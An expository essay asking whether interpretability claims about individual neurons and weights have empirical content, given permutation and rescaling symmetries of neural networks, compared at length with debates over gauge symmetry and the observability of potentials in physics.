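# Neural network weight symmetries and gauge redundancy: which interpretability claims about neurons and weights have empirical content

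## Weight-level claims and the argument that they are empty

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network does this by examining its internal parts. Their findings often concern very small parts, such as one neuron that responds to curves, or six neurons that make a language model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

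However, many different parameter settings make a network compute exactly the same function, and the part that a researcher has described may have a different position or size in an equivalent network. Physicists call a similar redundancy gauge symmetry. A gauge transformation is usually understood to relate different descriptions of one physical state, and many physicists hold that quantities that change under it describe nothing observable. A parallel argument would imply that claims about single neurons and weights have no empirical content.

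### Neurons, weights and functions

A neuron in this sense is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed activation function. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), writes this as

Aᵢ = σ(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is the output, or activation, of neuron i, bᵢ is its bias, wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to the activation of neuron j, and σ is the activation function. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons stand in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The layers between input and output are hidden layers.

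A network's function maps every possible input to an output. Its weights (a term that usually includes the biases) produce this function, but other weights may produce the same one. A behaviour-level fact is one that follows from the function alone, such as the fact that a network returns 4 when both its inputs are 1. A weight-level claim is about particular weights, neurons or other components of the network.

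### Three sample claims

"Neuron 37 detects curves" simplifies a claim in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) about neuron 3b:379 in the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues use "detects" to mean that the neuron responds to curves themselves rather than to something that accompanies them, tolerates wide variation in radius, colour and texture, and has no other meaningful function. To check this, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The team also drew artificial curves, some of which raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average.

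Researchers make similar claims about language models. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts to search Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that matter together. They report that one group of nine neurons detects the plural ending -s. When they set those nine activations to zero, the model's preferred continuation of "Finally, some NGOs" changed from "are" to "leaders", as if the text had read "NGO". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that roughly a hundred neurons in the same model are enough to control whether it produces a singular or plural verb.

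The claim "this query coordinate tracks plurals" is about attention, which a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) uses to carry information from one token, a word or piece of a word, to another. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and the scores determine how much of each value goes into the head's output. A query coordinate is one number in a query vector, and the claim is that this number rises when the token is plural.

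Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, consider it an unwarranted assumption that "positions in the hidden state vectors mean something". They imagine a model that stores "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). An engineer could convert it into a model that stores them as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) and produces the same outputs, as long as no nonlinear function is applied to the vectors. A published claim similar to the query claim avoids raw coordinates. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a small language model's weight matrices into simpler pieces and found a piece of a query matrix that becomes active on some forms of the verb "to be". An optimisation procedure picked out that piece, which need not line up with any single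 coordinate.

The inference "this weight is large, so it matters" has been used in pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) explains that a pruning method gives every weight an importance score and deletes the lowest scorers, and that magnitude alone worked well as the score for large networks if fine-tuning followed. Magnitude is a poor guide in large language models, so a method called Wanda multiplies a weight's magnitude by the size of the activations that reach it. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that deleting the largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B did no harm, although they were larger (up to 1.20) than those of OLMo-1B (up to 0.83), where a few such weights are critical.

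These pruning results are evidence against the claim about large weights if it is read as an empirical generalisation. The emptiness argument is more radical because, if it is right, the claim has no empirical content for the pruning experiments to test.

### An example network and its two symmetries

A network small enough to check by hand shows where the trouble comes from. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, one hidden layer of two neurons, and no biases:

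h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2), y = 3h1 + h2

At the input (1, 1) both neurons have activation 1, and the output is 3 + 1 = 4. If we list the two neurons in the opposite order, and each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, the weights move to different positions but the output is still 4. The output is also unchanged if we instead multiply the incoming weights of h1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, which changes the values of those weights.

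| Setting | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | At input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2) | h2 = ReLU(x2) | y = 3h1 + h2 | h1 = 1, h2 = 1, y = 4 |
| Swapped | h1 = ReLU(x2) | h2 = ReLU(2x1 − x2) | y = h1 + 3h2 | h1 = 1, h2 = 1, y = 4 |
| Rescaled | h1 = ReLU(20x1 − 10x2) | h2 = ReLU(x2) | y = 0.3h1 + h2 | h1 = 10, h2 = 1, y = 4 |

The agreement holds at every input. The swap only changes the order in which the network adds two numbers. The rescaling leaves the output unchanged because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z) for any z, and the outgoing weight cancels the factor of 10. The factor has to be positive. The blog post *Swap and Scale* allows any non-zero number, but with a factor of −1 the first neuron would compute ReLU(−1) = 0 at the input (1, 1), and the output would drop to 1.

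A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same on every possible input. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) write this condition as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x), where θ is the weight setting, g the transformation and x any input. Their survey also covers looser symmetries that preserve only the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) or the outputs on some of the data. The argument that weight-level claims are empty depends on the strict version. The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that parameter symmetries can reach from it.

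Orbits in real networks are very large. A hidden layer of N neurons has N! orderings, and each layer that Shilov and colleagues searched has 14,336 neurons. If the activation function is ReLU, rescaling adds a continuous, infinite range of further settings. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, applied 200 random rescalings to a trained network with 20 hidden ReLU neurons. The average change in output never exceeded about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

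### Invariant, variant and equivariant claims

A quantity is invariant if it has the same value across an orbit. Outputs are trivially invariant, but some quantities inside the network are invariant too. One example is based on the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector times the size of its outgoing weight. In the original setting, this product is √5 × 3, or about 6.7, for h1 and 1 × 1 = 1 for h2. Terin points out that rescaling doesn't change such products, because it shrinks the outgoing weight by the same factor by which it lengthens the incoming vector. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the sum of the products either. The claim that the products add up to about 7.7 is therefore invariant, even though it is about weights.

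A quantity is variant if its value changes across the orbit. For example, the claim "the largest weight in this network is 3" is true of the original setting but false of the rescaled one, where the largest weight is 20.

Equivariant quantities also change, but in a way that the transformation determines. At the input (2, 1), the original network has the activations (3, 1), and the swapped network has (1, 3). The claim "the first neuron has the higher activation" becomes false after the swap, but a reader who knows about the swap can correct it by changing "first" to "second". Mathematicians who study these symmetries routinely make this correction. For example, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) treats lists of hidden activations as the same if they differ only in the order of the neurons,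 provided that everything else indexed by neuron is reordered in the same way.

### Shalizi's objection

Shalizi's version of the worry comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many correlated measurements by a few hidden variables called factors. It began in 1904, when Charles Spearman tried to explain schoolchildren's correlated marks by a single factor, general intelligence. Later versions allow several factors and use the model X = Fw + ε, where X holds the measurements, F each person's factor scores, w the loadings that connect factors to measurements, and ε the noise. In *Factor Models*, Shalizi (2016) inserts a rotation matrix o and its inverse oᵀ between F and w. The scores become Fo and the loadings become oᵀw, but the two matrices cancel, so the model fits the measurements exactly as well as before. Shalizi calls this the rotation problem and asks of the factors,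 "how on Earth can we interpret them?"

*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) traces the formal statement of this result to Anderson and Rubin, who proved it in 1956 for factors with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

Shalizi's notebook on neural networks raises the same problem for a network without activation functions. Without its ReLUs, the example network has h1 = 2x1 − x2 and h2 = x2. We can replace the first neuron with k1 = h1 + h2 = 2x1, keep the second, and change the output to y = 3k1 − 2h2. The network still computes 6x1 − 2x2, but no neuron now computes 2x1 − x2, so the claim that a single neuron represents that combination is true of only one of infinitely many ways to write the same function. Shalizi argues that if real networks have anything like this freedom, that is a good reason not to interpret specific units as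 representing specific features, even when inputs with those features activate them strongly. Unit 37 in one network may represent the face of somebody's grandmother while completely equivalent networks have no such unit. Shalizi attributes the feature's alignment with a single unit to luck in where the optimiser started.

The objection is conditional, because *Symmetries of Neural Networks* grants that nonlinear activation functions complicate the picture and leaves open how much of the rotation problem survives them. The notebook states more firmly that input-output data can at best identify the class of all weight settings that produce the same mapping, never one member of the class. A companion page, *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015), adds that some other source of knowledge might justify preferring one coordinate system, but that the observable variables cannot.

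Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the hidden activations of a trained digit classifier by an invertible matrix and adjusted the final layer to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the similarities between activation vectors changed. The lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after had an average overlap of only 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cain's transformation added a linear map after the activation function, rather than only changing the values of the existing weights. Theiss and colleagues keep the architecture fixed. They show that two ReLU networks with more neurons than their function requires can compute exactly the same function and still have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity between their responses to different inputs.

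### The argument in premises

The emptiness argument runs as follows.

1. Weight settings that a parameter symmetry connects behave identically: they give the same output on every possible input.
2. A variant quantity takes different values at such settings. That difference in value therefore makes no difference to behaviour.
3. A claim that makes no difference to any observation has no empirical content.
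4. Claims about variant quantities therefore have no empirical content.

Premise 1 is true by the definition of a parameter symmetry. Premise 2 follows from it and, as stated, also covers equivariant quantities, since their values change too. Premise 3 is a philosophical principle, and a researcher who presents "neuron 37 detects curves" as an experimental finding has little reason to reject it.

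The argument moves from a claim about a network's outputs (premise 2) to a claim about any observation of it (premise 3), so the conclusion follows only if we also assume that every observation of a network is an observation of its outputs. Researchers who have a network's weights can print them, record activations while the network runs, or set one neuron to zero and run it again, as Shilov and colleagues did with their nine neurons. A defender of the argument can respond that a saved weight only shows which of many equivalent descriptions somebody happened to save.

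Philosophers of physics have found a similar assumption in their own version of the argument. *Same-diff?* (2021) formulates the "unobservability thesis" as the claim that nobody can observe quantities that vary under transformations which preserve all the dynamical facts. According to the paper, the thesis holds under certain assumptions about measurement, in particular that the symmetry also covers the physical process of measuring. *On the detection of absolute velocity in a Newtonian universe* (2026) examines an influential 2022 analysis by the philosopher David Wallace, which aims to derive the undetectability of variant quantities from dynamics alone. It traces Wallace's conclusion to a stipulation that a detector's readout must not depend on variant quantities. If that diagnosis is right, undetectability depends partly on the symmetry and partly on a decision about what counts as a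 detector.

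## Why gauge-dependent quantities in physics are called unobservable

The standard example of a variant quantity in physics is the electric potential. Physicists and philosophers have several reasons for denying that its values describe anything in the world. An analogy with another case is supported only by the reasons that also apply there, so it helps to distinguish them.

### Potentials and gauge transformations

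Siméon Denis Poisson introduced the potential into the theory of stationary charges in 1813. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025), by John Dougherty, explains, the potential assigns to each point the energy per unit of charge that a particle would have if it suddenly appeared there. Forces depend only on how the potential changes from place to place. If φ is the potential and E the electric field (the force per unit of charge), then

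E = −∇φ

where ∇φ collects the rates of change of φ in the three directions of space. Adding one constant to φ everywhere leaves these rates as they were. A lamp whose contacts are at 0 and 12 volts glows as brightly as one whose contacts are at 1,000 and 1,012 volts.

A vector potential, which assigns an arrow to each point, does a similar job for magnetism. Modern physics combines the two into a four-potential Aᵢ. The index i runs from 0 (time) to 3, A₀ is the electric potential, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the components of the vector potential. The electric and magnetic fields are the six independent components of

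Fᵢⱼ = ∂ᵢAⱼ − ∂ⱼAᵢ

where ∂ᵢ stands for the rate of change in direction i.

A gauge transformation takes any smooth function χ that assigns a number to every place and time, and adds its rates of change to the potential. Aᵢ becomes Aᵢ + ∂ᵢχ, or in shorthand A → A + dχ. The field Fᵢⱼ becomes Fᵢⱼ + ∂ᵢ∂ⱼχ − ∂ⱼ∂ᵢχ. The last two terms cancel because the order in which we take the two rates of change doesn't matter, so the field is unchanged.

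For example, the vector potential (0, 2x, 0) produces a uniform magnetic field of strength 2 in the z direction, since the z component of the field is ∂A₂/∂x − ∂A₁/∂y. The transformation with χ = −2xy turns this potential into (−2y, 0, 0), which produces the same field. At the point x = 3, y = 1, the first potential is (0, 6, 0) and the second is (−2, 0, 0), so they differ in both length and direction.

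Because χ can have a different value at each place and time, physicists call this symmetry local. A constant shift of the electric potential is the special case in which χ is the same everywhere in space and grows steadily with time. The word "gauge" comes from Hermann Weyl, who in 1918 proposed a theory in which the scale for measuring lengths was a free choice at every point. That theory failed, but in 1928 Weyl applied the idea to quantum mechanics, where the free choice is the phase of a charged particle's wave function (roughly, where in its cycle the wave is).

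### Maxwell and the charged vessel

James Clerk Maxwell, whose theory of electromagnetism used both potentials, thought that the electric potential did not represent a physical state. The argument relies on an experiment by Michael Faraday. If a hollow metal vessel completely surrounds several bodies, charging or discharging the outside of the vessel has no effect on them, even though their potential rises and falls with the vessel's. An experimenter can show this change in potential by pushing a wire connected to the earth through a hole in the vessel, because charging the vessel then changes the potential difference between the bodies and the wire.

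Maxwell compared electric potential with temperature, which plays the same mathematical role in the theory of heat as potential does in electrostatics. Raising the temperature of everything in a vessel would burn the contents, but raising the potential of everything in it has no effect. He concluded that the potential is "a mere scientific concept".

The experiment supports a narrower claim than this phrase suggests, namely that raising all the potentials in the vessel together does nothing to the bodies inside. It gives no reason to doubt differences in potential, one of which can be detected with the wire through the hole. This is why philosophers compare the vessel to Galileo's ship, whose passengers cannot tell from below deck whether it is moving. Maxwell did not extend the argument to the vector potential. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took the vector potential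 to measure a real state of tension in matter and thought that it might be the fundamental quantity of the whole theory. Later physicists came to doubt the vector potential as Maxwell had doubted the electric potential.

### Three grounds for calling the potential empty

One reason to call the potential unobservable is that no measurement reveals its value. Maxwell believed that the vector potential satisfies what physicists now call the Coulomb condition, which makes it resemble the flow of an incompressible fluid. But under this condition the electric potential at a point depends on where every charge in the universe is at that moment, which seems to conflict with the finite speed of electromagnetic effects. George FitzGerald proposed a different condition, now called the Lorenz condition, under which waves in the potentials travel at the speed of light. No measurement can settle this apparent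 disagreement about how influences spread, because gauge transformations relate any potential that satisfies one of the conditions to infinitely many that do not, and all of them have the same observable effects.

The lack of a measurement also makes it hard to say what a claim about the potential means. Physicists can define a newton as the force that gives one kilogram a certain acceleration, and an ampere by the force between two wires. They cannot pick out a value of the four-potential this way, because every value plays the same role in the theory as its gauge transforms.

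*On Surplus Structure Arguments* (Fletcher, 2018) examines a version of this argument by the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta. Dasgupta infers from the complete laws of motion that a variant feature is undetectable, and then concludes that it is not real, on the principle that we should dispense with undetectable structure.

A symmetry of the equations is not enough to infer that a quantity is undetectable. Dewar (2017), in *Sophistication about Symmetries*, gives an example from electromagnetism. In the potential formulation, Maxwell's equations state which electric current goes with which potential. We can therefore add any field to the potential, add the matching current, and still satisfy the equations. This transformation is formally a symmetry, but it may create a current where there was none, which is a physical change. Dewar concludes that the equations are incomplete, since they leave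 out the behaviour of charged matter. Dasgupta avoids such cases by counting as symmetries only transformations that also preserve everything observable. Fletcher agrees, but doubts that anybody can settle what is observable before interpreting the theory. He thinks that our views of what is observable and our interpretation of the theory have to be adjusted to each other as new experiments and arguments come in.

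Dasgupta also allows the inference from "undetectable" to "not real" only when an alternative theory does without the feature and is no worse in other respects. On this view, Newton was right to keep absolute space, even though absolute velocity is undetectable, because nobody yet had a theory of spacetime without it.

A second reason is that the equations do not determine how the potential evolves. If a history of the potential A satisfies Maxwell's equations, then so does A + dχ, where χ is zero everywhere until noon tomorrow and varies in some region afterwards. The two histories agree until noon and then diverge, so even the complete history of the potential up to noon does not determine its later values. Maxwell's equations do determine the electric and magnetic fields, which are the same in both histories. The physicist Paul Dirac inferred that if physics is deterministic, only gauge-invariant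 quantities can be physical.

Someone who believes in the potential can avoid this argument by accepting that the potential evolves indeterministically, although this indeterminism never shows up in an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that "imposing determinism by philosophical fiat" is no better than introducing indeterminism. The argument also depends on the freedom to choose χ differently at different times. If the only freedom were a constant shift, the same at all times, the potential's value today would determine its value tomorrow, and the argument would not apply.

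The remaining reason for calling the potential unobservable is that physics can do without it. Oliver Heaviside and Heinrich Hertz reformulated Maxwell's theory using only fields and currents. They replaced the equation that derives the fields from the potential with one that constrains the fields directly. Hertz called the vector potential scaffolding, and Heaviside complained that the potentials hid useful relations. By the end of the nineteenth century, most physicists accepted that the two versions were in some sense equivalent.

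The reformulation proves that the predictions of classical electromagnetism do not require a potential, but not that there is no potential. Dewar argues that the reformulated theory loses an explanation. If the electric field is by definition the gradient of a potential, it follows mathematically that the field of stationary charges never circulates around a closed loop. A theory that starts from the field has to add this as a separate law. More importantly, a reformulation is adequate only for the phenomena it was built to cover, and quantum mechanics predicts a new one.

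### The Aharonov–Bohm effect

In 1959 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm considered an experiment in which charged particles pass through two slits and form a pattern of bright and dark bands on a screen. A long coil sits between the slits. Its magnetic field stays entirely inside it, and a shield keeps the particles out. They predicted that changing the current in the coil would shift the bands, even though the particles travel only through regions where the electric and magnetic fields are zero. Experiments from 1960 onwards appeared to confirm this.

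The potential outside the coil is not zero, and no gauge transformation can make it zero. To see why, take a closed path around the coil and add up the potential along it. In units that absorb the particle's charge, this total determines a number called the phase factor:

exp(i ∮ A·dx)

Replacing A with A + dχ changes the total by the value of χ at the end of the path minus its value at the start. A closed path ends where it starts, so the change is zero. A potential of the form dχ therefore gives a total of zero around a closed path, but the potential around the coil generally gives a total that depends on the current.

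The effect is thus a serious problem for the claim that the fields are all there is, at least if only what is present along the particles' route can influence them. It gives much less support for treating gauge-dependent values as real. The position of the bands depends on the phase factor, which is gauge-invariant, so the experiment cannot reveal whether the potential at a given point is 2 or 6.

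Philosophers have questioned several steps in the argument that the Aharonov–Bohm effect shows the potential is real. One objection is that the field inside the coil could act on the particles at a distance. Others are that the standard analysis assumes an infinitely long coil and perfect shielding, and that it combines a classical field with quantum particles and so has little bearing on nineteenth-century physics.

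### Significant, surplus or scaffolding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sorts interpretations of the potential into three groups. Those in the "significant" group take the potential to describe a real feature of the world that the theory needs. Richard Feynman seems to have held such a view, because he counted a field as real if we have to specify it at a particle's position to work out how the particle moves. This view easily explains the Aharonov–Bohm effect, but it implies that there are facts that no evidence could establish and that the laws are indeterministic. Many philosophers presume that it is wrong for these reasons.

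On a surplus interpretation, the potential is part of the theory's content but is redundant, and gauge-equivalent potentials represent the same state of affairs. It is then hard to explain why a redundant quantity is so useful. Physicists used gauge invariance as a guide in constructing the Standard Model of particle physics, and the philosopher Michael Redhead worried that the surplus interpretation gives pure mathematics a "mysterious, even mystical" role in physics.

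A scaffolding interpretation treats the potential as something outside the theory's content, much like the choice of letters for variables. This requires a formulation without the potential. Heaviside and Hertz provided one for classical electromagnetism, but the Aharonov–Bohm effect requires more than the fields in their formulation. The most popular replacement treats the phase factors of all closed paths as the basic quantities. Dewar considers it an open question whether anyone can write down a suitable set of equations for them.

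Phase factors also make physics holistic, because a complete description of each part of a region can leave facts about the whole region undetermined. Suppose we divide a ring around the coil into two overlapping arcs. Neither arc contains a path that encircles the coil, so the phase factors within each arc are the same whatever the current. The whole ring does contain such paths, and their phase factors vary with the current.

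Quantum calculations are sometimes offered as evidence for the surplus and scaffolding views. These calculations average over all potentials, and the average is undefined. Physicists repair it with gauge fixing, for example by adding a term based on the Lorenz or Coulomb condition. On these views, the problem arises because the calculation counts each physical state infinitely many times, and the extra term picks out a smaller set of representatives. But the repaired calculation still ranges over all potentials, so it does not replace each class of equivalent potentials with a single member.

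### Rovelli's spaceships

The physicist Carlo Rovelli disputes the idea that gauge-dependent quantities are mere redundancy. Rovelli (2013), in *Why Gauge?*, imagines a world that contains only N spaceships in a line, with positions x₁ to x_N. Their motion follows from the Lagrangian (a function from which physicists derive equations of motion)

L = ½ Σ (ẋₙ₊₁ − ẋₙ)²

where a dot indicates velocity and the sum runs over neighbouring ships. Only differences in velocity appear in it. We can therefore add any function of time λ(t) to all the positions at once, and the equations will still hold. The individual positions are gauge-dependent, and the N − 1 distances between neighbours are invariant.

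A second fleet of M ships, with positions y₁ to y_M, has M − 1 invariant distances of its own. The two fleets interact through the term ½(ẏ₁ − ẋ_N)², which connects the last ship of the first fleet to the first ship of the second. The combined fleet has N + M − 1 invariant distances, one more than the two fleets had separately. The additional one is the gap between the fleets, y₁ − x_N, where y₁ and x_N are each gauge-dependent within their own fleet. If we had kept only the distances within each fleet, we could not have described the interaction without adding a new variable.

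Rovelli concludes that gauge-dependent quantities are "handles" through which systems couple to one another. In electromagnetism, for example, the standard term for the interaction with electrons contains the potential A, not the field F. *Why Gauge?* also argues that these quantities are measurable in a sense. A measuring device is a second system, and it can interact with a gauge-dependent variable of the first as long as the whole interaction is gauge-invariant. The resulting number cannot be predicted from the dynamics of the measured system alone. Rovelli's main example is the time on a clock, which we read routinely even though the equations of motion do not predict when we will look. On this reading, Dirac's argument shows that gauge-dependent quantities are unpredictable but leaves open whether we can measure them.

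Rovelli (2020), in *Gauge is more than mathematical redundancy*, adds the example of a black hole. In general relativity, the position of a solitary black hole is pure gauge. Astronomers still assign positions to real black holes by locating them relative to their host galaxies.

Rovelli grants that, at least outside quantum theory, we can always enlarge the system to include the apparatus and then speak only of invariants, so his disagreement with the orthodox view is smaller than it first seems. A measurement gives an invariant relation between the system and something else, and Rovelli describes this as measuring the system's gauge-dependent quantity relative to that other thing. The parable shows that a list of each part's invariants can leave out facts about the whole, but not that a lone fleet has an absolute position.

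### Teh's reply

The philosopher Nicholas Teh accepts that gauge-dependent quantities carry information about possible couplings but doubts that the spaceships are a good model of the theories that matter. The most important of these are Yang–Mills theories, which Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced in 1954 by extending gauge transformations to ones that exchange types of particle. In *Some remarks on Rovelli's 'Why Gauge?'* (2013), Teh compares the spaceships with a simpler theory of the same general kind, in which an electromagnetic field interacts with a charged scalar field, and finds three differences.

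Distances between spaceships relate the ships, but it is less clear what a gauge field's invariants relate. If they relate the potential's values at different points, then local differences between those values give only the fields, and the Aharonov–Bohm effect shows that we also need quantities defined on whole loops.

The counting argument also has a problem. Each fleet can be described without the other, so we can count their invariants separately and compare the sum with the total for the combined system. A realistic charged field with a local symmetry can't be described independently in this way, because comparing its phase at two points already requires a gauge field. Teh can instead start from a charged field with a global symmetry, which changes the phase by the same amount everywhere, and show that coupling it to electromagnetism requires a local symmetry. But joining the two systems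 this way changes one of them.

Measurement also differs between the parable and Yang–Mills theory. In the parable, one fleet serves as the reference for the other. In a Yang–Mills theory, as *Why Gauge?* itself describes, the natural procedure is to compare one piece of matter with a standard piece, and the gauge field supplies the relation between them.

These points weaken the analogy more than the thesis. But Teh notes that a strong version of the thesis would need a general proof that systems can couple only through gauge-dependent variables, and leaves that question open. Guay (2017), in *Why gauge?*, acknowledges some of the criticism but finds Rovelli's claim more robust in a version of electrodynamics from condensed matter physics.

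### Reduced and sophisticated theories

James Weatherall objects to a different part of the orthodox view. The term "gauge theory" can mean either a theory with excess structure or a theory with a certain mathematical form, which electromagnetism, Yang–Mills theory and general relativity share. In *Understanding Gauge* (2015), Weatherall argues that theories of that form need not have excess structure.

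The argument depends on whether two mathematical objects are isomorphic, meaning that some map between them preserves all their structure, as a rotation of a sphere does. Weatherall suggests that a theory has excess structure if it has non-isomorphic models that we take to represent the same situation. The potential formulation of electromagnetism has excess structure by this criterion. A potential that is zero everywhere and a potential of the form dχ both represent empty space with no fields, but if χ varies, no map that preserves the theory's structure turns one into the other.

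Another formulation, which passes the test, attaches a circle of possible phases to each point of spacetime, with no mark on any circle to indicate zero. A connection is a rule for carrying a phase from each point to its neighbours. If we mark a zero on every circle, we can describe the connection by a potential, and if we move the marks, the potential undergoes a gauge transformation. Without the marks, gauge transformations are just isomorphisms. Weatherall makes the same case for Yang–Mills theory and general relativity. An erratum corrects one of the paper's proofs and suggests that the version with circles has even less structure than the version with fields alone.

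Dewar generalises this into a choice between two responses to symmetry. Reduction replaces the theory with one that mentions only invariant quantities, as Heaviside and Hertz did. Sophistication keeps the original equations but reinterprets them so that symmetry-related models become isomorphic. Dewar's simplest illustration is a world containing only left and right gloves, whose laws stay the same if we swap "left" and "right". A reduced theory has only the relation "has the same handedness as". A sophisticated theory keeps two kinds of glove, but in it there is no fact about which kind in one possible world is the left-handed kind in another. For electrostatics, sophistication means that the potential takes values on a line with distances but no zero point.

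Dewar objects that reduction loses explanations. Sophistication avoids this loss and is often easier to achieve. Under what Dewar calls the external method, one can simply declare that the symmetries count as isomorphisms. The internal method describes new objects, such as a line with no zero point, for which the symmetries are already isomorphisms.

Bradley and Weatherall (2025), in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, accept the external method but argue that internal sophistication does not differ from reduction in any way that matters for physics. The distinction is clear for the gloves, where we can either write new axioms or reinterpret the old ones. Physicists, however, present a field theory by constructing a class of mathematical objects and saying which of them are isomorphic, rather than by listing axioms in formal logic. They do this whether the objects are fields or connections,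 so by this standard both formulations of electromagnetism are reduced, or both are sophisticated. Bradley and Weatherall think the choice between the two formulations should depend on practical matters, such as whether a formulation lets us represent the relations between subsystems.

March and Read (2025), in *What is this sophistication thing anyway?*, defend the distinction between reduced and sophisticated theories by arguing that a theory is reduced or sophisticated only relative to another theory, a map between the two, and a set of symmetries. Bradley and Weatherall think this definition succeeds on its own terms but is irrelevant to Dewar's problem, since whether a theory's symmetry is objectionable presumably does not depend on which other theory we compare it with.

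We can make progress without settling this dispute by asking when physicists have to deal with a symmetry explicitly. Gomes (2026), in *Making Symmetry Explicit*, surveys standard textbooks and finds that physicists can ignore a symmetry if it preserves everything their formalism treats as fixed background, just as nobody worries about the "gauge freedom" to rotate a globe. Gauge transformations are therefore prominent in textbooks that use potentials and mostly invisible in those that use connections. Even with connections, physicists have to handle the symmetry explicitly in two cases: in quantum theory, where they compare and combine different states, and in the treatment of subsystems, where they fit the description of one region to that of its neighbour.

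## Whether transforming part of a system makes a gauge symmetry observable

The best-known observation of a symmetry also depends on a subsystem. Galileo asked readers to imagine doing various experiments below deck on a large ship, first while it is at rest and then while it moves at a steady speed. The results are the same, so someone in the cabin can't use them to tell whether the ship is moving, but could tell by looking out at the shore.

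This follows from the symmetry of mechanics under boosts, which add the same constant velocity to everything they are applied to. Boosting the whole universe would leave the ship's velocity relative to the shore unchanged, and most philosophers of physics would regard the result as the same universe in different coordinates. Boosting only the ship would change that velocity. A transformation that merely redescribes a whole system can therefore be a real change when applied to only part of it.

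Philosophers disagree about whether gauge transformations can also work like this. If they can, a gauge-dependent quantity might be like a ship's velocity, which has no absolute value but still affects the ship's relations to other things.

### Two conditions for observing a symmetry

Brading and Brown (2004), in *Are Gauge Symmetry Transformations Observable?*, set out two conditions for observing a symmetry directly, adapted from the philosopher Peter Kosso. The Transformation Condition requires that transforming a subsystem relative to some reference system makes an observable difference. The Symmetry Condition requires that the change is undetectable from within the subsystem. A symmetry that meets both conditions has direct empirical significance. Boosting a ship meets both, since the view of the shore reveals the ship's motion and experiments in the cabin do not.

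The subsystem has to be effectively isolated, but only while we check the Symmetry Condition. Brading and Brown point out that a moving ship may later hit rocks that a stationary ship would have avoided. The collision ends the isolation, but it also shows that the two situations differed. The transformation doesn't have to be one that anyone can carry out. We can't boost a planet, but we can compare two possible situations that differ by such a boost.

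Symmetries also have indirect empirical significance, through the laws that have them. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that global symmetries, which apply the same change everywhere, are connected with conservation laws. Local symmetries tightly restrict the equations a theory can have. All sides accept that gauge symmetry has this indirect significance and disagree only about whether it also has direct significance.

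### The orthodox view and its variants

Local symmetries cannot have direct significance, according to a simple argument. If a transformation can vary freely from point to point, then one that changes only a subsystem seems to be just another symmetry of the whole universe. It would then leave the universe physically unchanged, and an observer outside the subsystem would notice no difference. The argument does not apply to boosts, because they have to be the same everywhere.

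Kosso, Brading and Brown, and Richard Healey all concluded, in different ways, that local symmetries have only indirect significance. Much of the discussion concerns an experiment that the physicist Gerard 't Hooft described in 1980. A beam of electrons splits in two, and the halves travel separately before they meet at a screen, where they form bright and dark bands. A phase-shifter placed in the upper path moves the wave there by half a cycle. Suppose that without it, the two halves reach some point on the screen with amplitude 1 each. The total is 2, and the brightness, which is proportional to the square of the total's size, is 4. The phase-shifter changes the upper amplitude to −1, so the total is 0 and the point is dark.

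Kosso treated inserting the phase-shifter as a local gauge transformation of the electrons. On his reading, we can observe the transformation but not the invariance, because the pattern changes. We can restore the invariance only by adding a force, electromagnetism, to the theory. Kosso concluded that the local symmetry is observable only indirectly. On the same reading, we can observe the invariance under a global phase transformation, because identical phase-shifters in both paths leave the pattern unchanged.

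Brading and Brown agree with the verdict on local symmetry but think that Kosso, following 't Hooft, misinterpreted the experiment. A local gauge transformation multiplies the whole wave function at each point by a factor exp(iθ(x)), where θ can differ from point to point, so both amplitudes at any point on the screen get the same factor. If that factor is i (a quarter of a cycle), the amplitudes become i and i, the total is 2i, and the brightness is still 4. No choice of θ can darken the point. The phase-shifter, by contrast, changes the phase of one component relative to the other.

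Brading and Brown also reject Kosso's claim about global phase symmetry. Two identical phase-shifters turn the amplitudes 1 and 1 into −1 and −1, which represent the same quantum state as before. The Transformation Condition fails because no observation shows that anything has been transformed. They conclude that only global symmetries of space and time, such as boosts, rotations and translations, have direct significance.

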